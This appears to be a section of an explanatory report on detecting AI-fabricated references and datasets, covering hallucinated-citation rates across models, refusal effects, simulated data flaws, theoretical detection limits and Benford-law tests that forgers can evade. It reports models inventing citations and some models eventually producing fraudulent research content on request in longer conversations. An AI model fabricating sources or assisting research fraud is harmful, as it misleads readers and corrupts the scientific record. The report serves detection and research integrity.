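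Most fabricated references remain after preprint moderation and journal publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation, which does not systematically check reference lists. They also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, and estimate that the published versions kept 85.3% of the hallucinated references.

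## How the traces change as models improve

Better language models could invent less, and what they still invent could look more like genuine material. Either change would make a detector's flags less reliable. As fabricated references become rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms, even if the remaining fakes are no more convincing.

### Fabricated references from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

In an early study that Naser summarises, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 entirely invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%.

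In some fields, the best current models almost never invent a citation. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of questions about Thai law, measures how often models working from memory cite a section that does not exist. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of its 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of its 3,692. A group of small Thai models invented between 2.0% and 23.8% of theirs.

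Statutes are probably easier for a model to reproduce correctly than scholarly papers, because there are far fewer of them and other texts quote them often. Claude Opus 4.8 still fabricated 21.3% of the references it supplied in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much web search helps. They based questions on the abstracts of research papers, half of which had only 5 to 30 citations, and followed each question with two more. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked for the source, read its full text where possible, and decided whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim.

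| Model | Faulty reference, no search | Faulty reference, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the faulty references but left many claims that the cited source did not support. A checker that only confirms a work exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

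GPT-5.2's 28.1% can't be compared directly with GPT-4's rate, because Fan and colleagues chose harder questions, counted claims instead of references, and required the details of a reference to be right. The topic alone can make a large difference. In another study that Naser cites, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Comparisons within one test are safer. Across the four subjects in HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without search or reasoning fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2.

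Models with search tools now use them for nearly every reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, three models searched for 97.4% of the entries they wrote, and their remaining difficulty was using the results well for unfamiliar papers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in real ChatGPT conversations, 92.7% of GPT-4o's links and 98.5% of GPT-5's came from the search results. The other links may still be genuine, so their share is not a fabrication rate.

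### Newer models that invent as much or more

Some newer models do no better than older ones. In Naser's audit, the fabrication rate fell from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini but rose from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models invent software package names when writing code. The best of five models tested in 2026 invented 3.63% of the packages it named, compared with 3.59% for the best model in a 2024 study. The five were mostly small and mid-sized models, so this result doesn't rule out progress among the strongest ones.

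Refusals complicate these comparisons because a model that declines more often can invent much less without knowing any more. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five models per package named (5.02%) but the lowest per answer (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about obscure facts. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version did not answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer 98 to 99% of the time and declined the rest. The small GPT-5 models gave a wrong answer in only 3 to 4% of such cases.

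A model that cites more often can produce more fake references without becoming less accurate. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 90 research-level mathematics problems each, without internet access. They extracted every apparent reference from the models' working and had an agent search the web for it.

| Older and newer model | References per problem | Fakes per problem | Share that were fake |
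|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9, 57.8 | 0.5, 11.6 | 10.2%, 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9, 60.0 | 0.1, 8.3 | 5.3%, 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5, 36.7 | 1.4, 7.7 | 21.5%, 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3, 32.7 | 4.5, 4.8 | 22.2%, 14.7% |

As a group, the newer models produced five times as many fakes per problem, but the share of fakes fell slightly, from about 19% to 17%. Son and colleagues suggest that developers trained the newer models to cite sources found with a search tool, and that the models kept citing when they didn't have the tool. They present this as a hypothesis, since the models also differ in size and training data.

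Fabrications in published papers can become more common even if models invent less, because more authors may be using models. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These numbers are small, and the 17 came from only seven publications.

How often a model fabricates on request depends on how often it refuses. In the test of 13 models that Scientific American describes, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once, but every model eventually helped with some requests in longer conversations. In a separate test by Anthropic, its own Claude Opus 4.6 produced usable fraudulent content about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3. A forger needs only one model that complies, so better refusals in some models may do little to reduce the number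 of fakes.

### When a program generates the numbers

A model's favourite numbers matter only if the model writes the numbers itself. Coronado-Blázquez compared models' choices with the output of Python's random number function, which covered the whole range as expected. According to *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), the dominant solution to models' poor sampling is now to have such a function draw the random numbers.

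Generating numbers with a program does not always remove the bias. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini models still strongly favoured some numbers when they used Python code to draw them. The researchers suspect that the tool kept starting the random number generator from the same seed, the number that determines the whole sequence. Results improved when they told the models to use the current time as the seed, which Gemini 3 Pro did most reliably. A repeated seed would not distort the digits within one long column, but it could produce the same sequence in two supposedly separate experiments. An investigator with both datasets could check for this, although no published study appears to have done so on model-made data.

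The program also needs a realistic description of what it simulates. Suppose it draws lengths of hospital stay from a bell curve with a mean of 8 days and a standard deviation of 6. About 9% of the stays would be negative. If the program replaced those values with zero, the digits would look ordinary, but far too many patients would appear to have left on the day they arrived.

In *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) found a similar fault in simulated physics data. They measured voltage and current in a short-circuit experiment, then had a language model write programs to produce the same kind of data. Real instruments make separate errors in voltage and current, so their readings never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms in the real data and 0.00000000000000005 ohms in the model's, about the size of a computer's rounding error. The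 program had evidently generated one quantity and calculated the other from it.

Giving the model the full experimental procedure did not solve the problem. The new data contained implausibly extreme values, and every voltage stayed below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range where the circuit's diodes change its behaviour. The simulated data also lacked the real sensor's noise pattern.

Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments this unfamiliar, however they are prompted, but a single experiment can't support such a broad claim. They suggest connecting a model to a physics simulator, which an agent that runs code can already use. In the fake eye trials, one round of revision removed most of the signs of fabrication.

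The table separates what researchers have tested from what is only an inference.

| Trace | Likely effect of using a program | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite numbers | Mostly disappear, unless the seed repeats | Tested on single random numbers, not whole datasets |
| Inconsistent means and p-values | Disappear if the program calculates them | Inferred from how the checks work |
| Wrong distribution of values | Can remain | Tested in one circuit experiment |
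| Wrong relationships between variables | Can remain, as either too little or too much agreement | Tested in the same experiment, which found too much |
| Missing instrument records | Remain missing unless the forger also invents them | Inferred |

### A limit on detection from appearance

If fakes become similar enough to genuine data, even a perfect detector will make mistakes. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, TV, between the distributions of genuine and fake items. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no item could come from both. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector,

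AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula above from a simpler limit. At any threshold, the detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate plus TV, or 1 if that sum is greater than 1. Averaging this maximum over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 5% false positive rate |
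|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 85% |

For example, suppose 20% of fakes have a flaw that never occurs in genuine data, 20% of genuine datasets have a feature that never occurs in fakes, and the rest are indistinguishable. TV is then 0.2. If we pair one random fake with one random genuine dataset, at least one of them has its distinguishing flaw or feature in 36% of pairs, and the detector can tell which is which. In the other 64%, it is right half the time by chance. Its AUROC is 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68, which equals the limit.

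A detector can perform poorly without having reached this limit. Huang and colleagues' detector caught few of GPT-5.2's papers at a strict threshold, but its AUROC of 0.883 requires a TV of at least about 0.52, so a better detector might catch many more. Some of the TV distance could come from differences in table size or type that are unrelated to fabrication.

Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that the distance between human and AI text shrank as the models of that time became more advanced. No published study appears to have estimated this for invented datasets or references. Detectors are improving too. Desai and colleagues report that frontier models can recognise a human or AI author from a single text.

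TV also has no single value for all uses. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that human writing varies with the writer and subject, AI writing varies with the model and prompt, and both keep changing. Genuine scientific tables similarly vary between fields, so a distance measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the distance on another. Schnell also stresses that the limit on detection depends on what data the detector receives. Given the raw data as well as the published table, the best possible detector can't do worse and may do much better.

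### Pooling evidence from one source

More samples can make up for a small difference between real and fake tables. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of invented tables and 40% of genuine ones, and they differ in no other way. TV is then 0.2, and flagging every table with the feature would catch 60% of the invented ones but also flag 40% of the genuine ones. Suppose instead that an investigator has 100 tables from one author and flags the author if at least 50 have the feature. This rule would catch about 98% of authors who invented all their tables and wrongly flag about 3% of honest ones.

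Chakraborty and colleagues proved that detection is possible in this way whenever TV is above zero. The number of samples required grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC)),

so halving TV requires four times as many samples for the same AUROC. In one of their experiments with prose, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

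The proof assumes that the samples are independent and share an origin. If an author copies one layout into 100 tables, the features of that layout provide little more evidence than they would in a single table. Chakraborty and colleagues show that more samples are needed when the samples are dependent. If every pair of tables had a correlation of 0.5, 100 tables would provide only about as much information on a feature's average frequency as two independent ones.

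Mixing sources also weakens the evidence. If only 10 of the 100 tables were invented, the expected number with the feature would rise from 40 to 42, which is well within chance variation. Pooling therefore suits cases such as the radiation laboratory, where Pitt and Hill had more than a thousand triplicates from one person. It helps little when a model has invented a single number in an otherwise genuine paper.

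### Forgers who know Benford's law

A forger who knows about a test can also make data that pass it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) considers traders who make the first digits of false customs declarations follow Benford's law. A first-digit test can't detect this, so Barabesi and colleagues developed tests for the rest of each number.

They scale each value to lie between 1 and 10 and remove its first digit, so 4,731 becomes 4.731 and then 0.731. Under Benford's law, the share of these remainders that are no larger than u is

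F(u) = Σ log10((d + u)/d), summed over d from 1 to 9.

For u = 0.5, the expected share is 54.7%. One of the tests finds the largest gap between the observed and expected shares across all values of u. In honest datasets of 500 numbers, this gap exceeds about 7.3 percentage points only 1% of the time. If a forger's later digits are spread evenly, about 50% of the remainders fall below 0.5, which is less than five points from the expected share. In simulations, this test caught only about 36% of such datasets.

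Another test compares sums of values. In Benford data, after scaling, the values that begin with each digit from 1 to 9 should add up to about the same total. Barabesi and colleagues compute a statistic from these nine totals and subtract the ordinary first-digit chi-square, which leaves mainly the evidence from later digits. The test detected about 60% of the datasets whose later digits were evenly spread.

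The two tests combined caught between 8% and nearly 100% of simulated fakes with 500 values, depending on how the later digits were generated. The false positive rate was about 1%. The first-digit chi-square test caught about 1% of the fakes, no more than expected by chance.

Barabesi and colleagues also applied the tests to two traders whom customs investigators considered suspicious. The first trader's 290 declared values had normal first digits (p = 0.6), but the test based on totals gave a p-value below 0.0001. The second trader's 2,298 values also passed the first-digit test, while the combined tests gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.004. The evidence against the second trader is weaker because he or she dealt in few kinds of goods, so genuine values might not follow Benford's law. The researchers say that legitimate trading patterns could explain such results and that only the authorities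 can establish fraud.

Rounding limits the use of these tests on scientific papers. When Barabesi and colleagues cut honest simulated values to three significant digits, the false positive rate rose to about 2%. With two digits, the tests rejected between 76% and 100% of honest datasets. An adjusted version allows for rounding but has a lower detection rate. Nobody appears to have tried the tests on data from a language model.

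### Checks that do not depend on appearance

Tests of appearance are also weak because the feature they measure can have several causes. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human. The detectors responded to predictable wording, which is common both in AI text and in writing by people using a second language.

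A check against an outside record avoids this problem, because giving an invented paper a more plausible title and author list does not add it to a bibliographic database. If a database lists 98% of genuine works and no invented ones, the lookup result has a TV of 0.98 between genuine and fabricated references, even if nobody could tell them apart by reading them. Gaps in the database reduce that distance. If only two thirds of genuine works were listed, TV would be about 0.67.

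A better model could make an invented results file more convincing, but a hospital's admission records or a publisher's archive are much harder for a forger to change because someone else controls them. These records are also harder for an outside investigator to obtain, especially when they contain private data.
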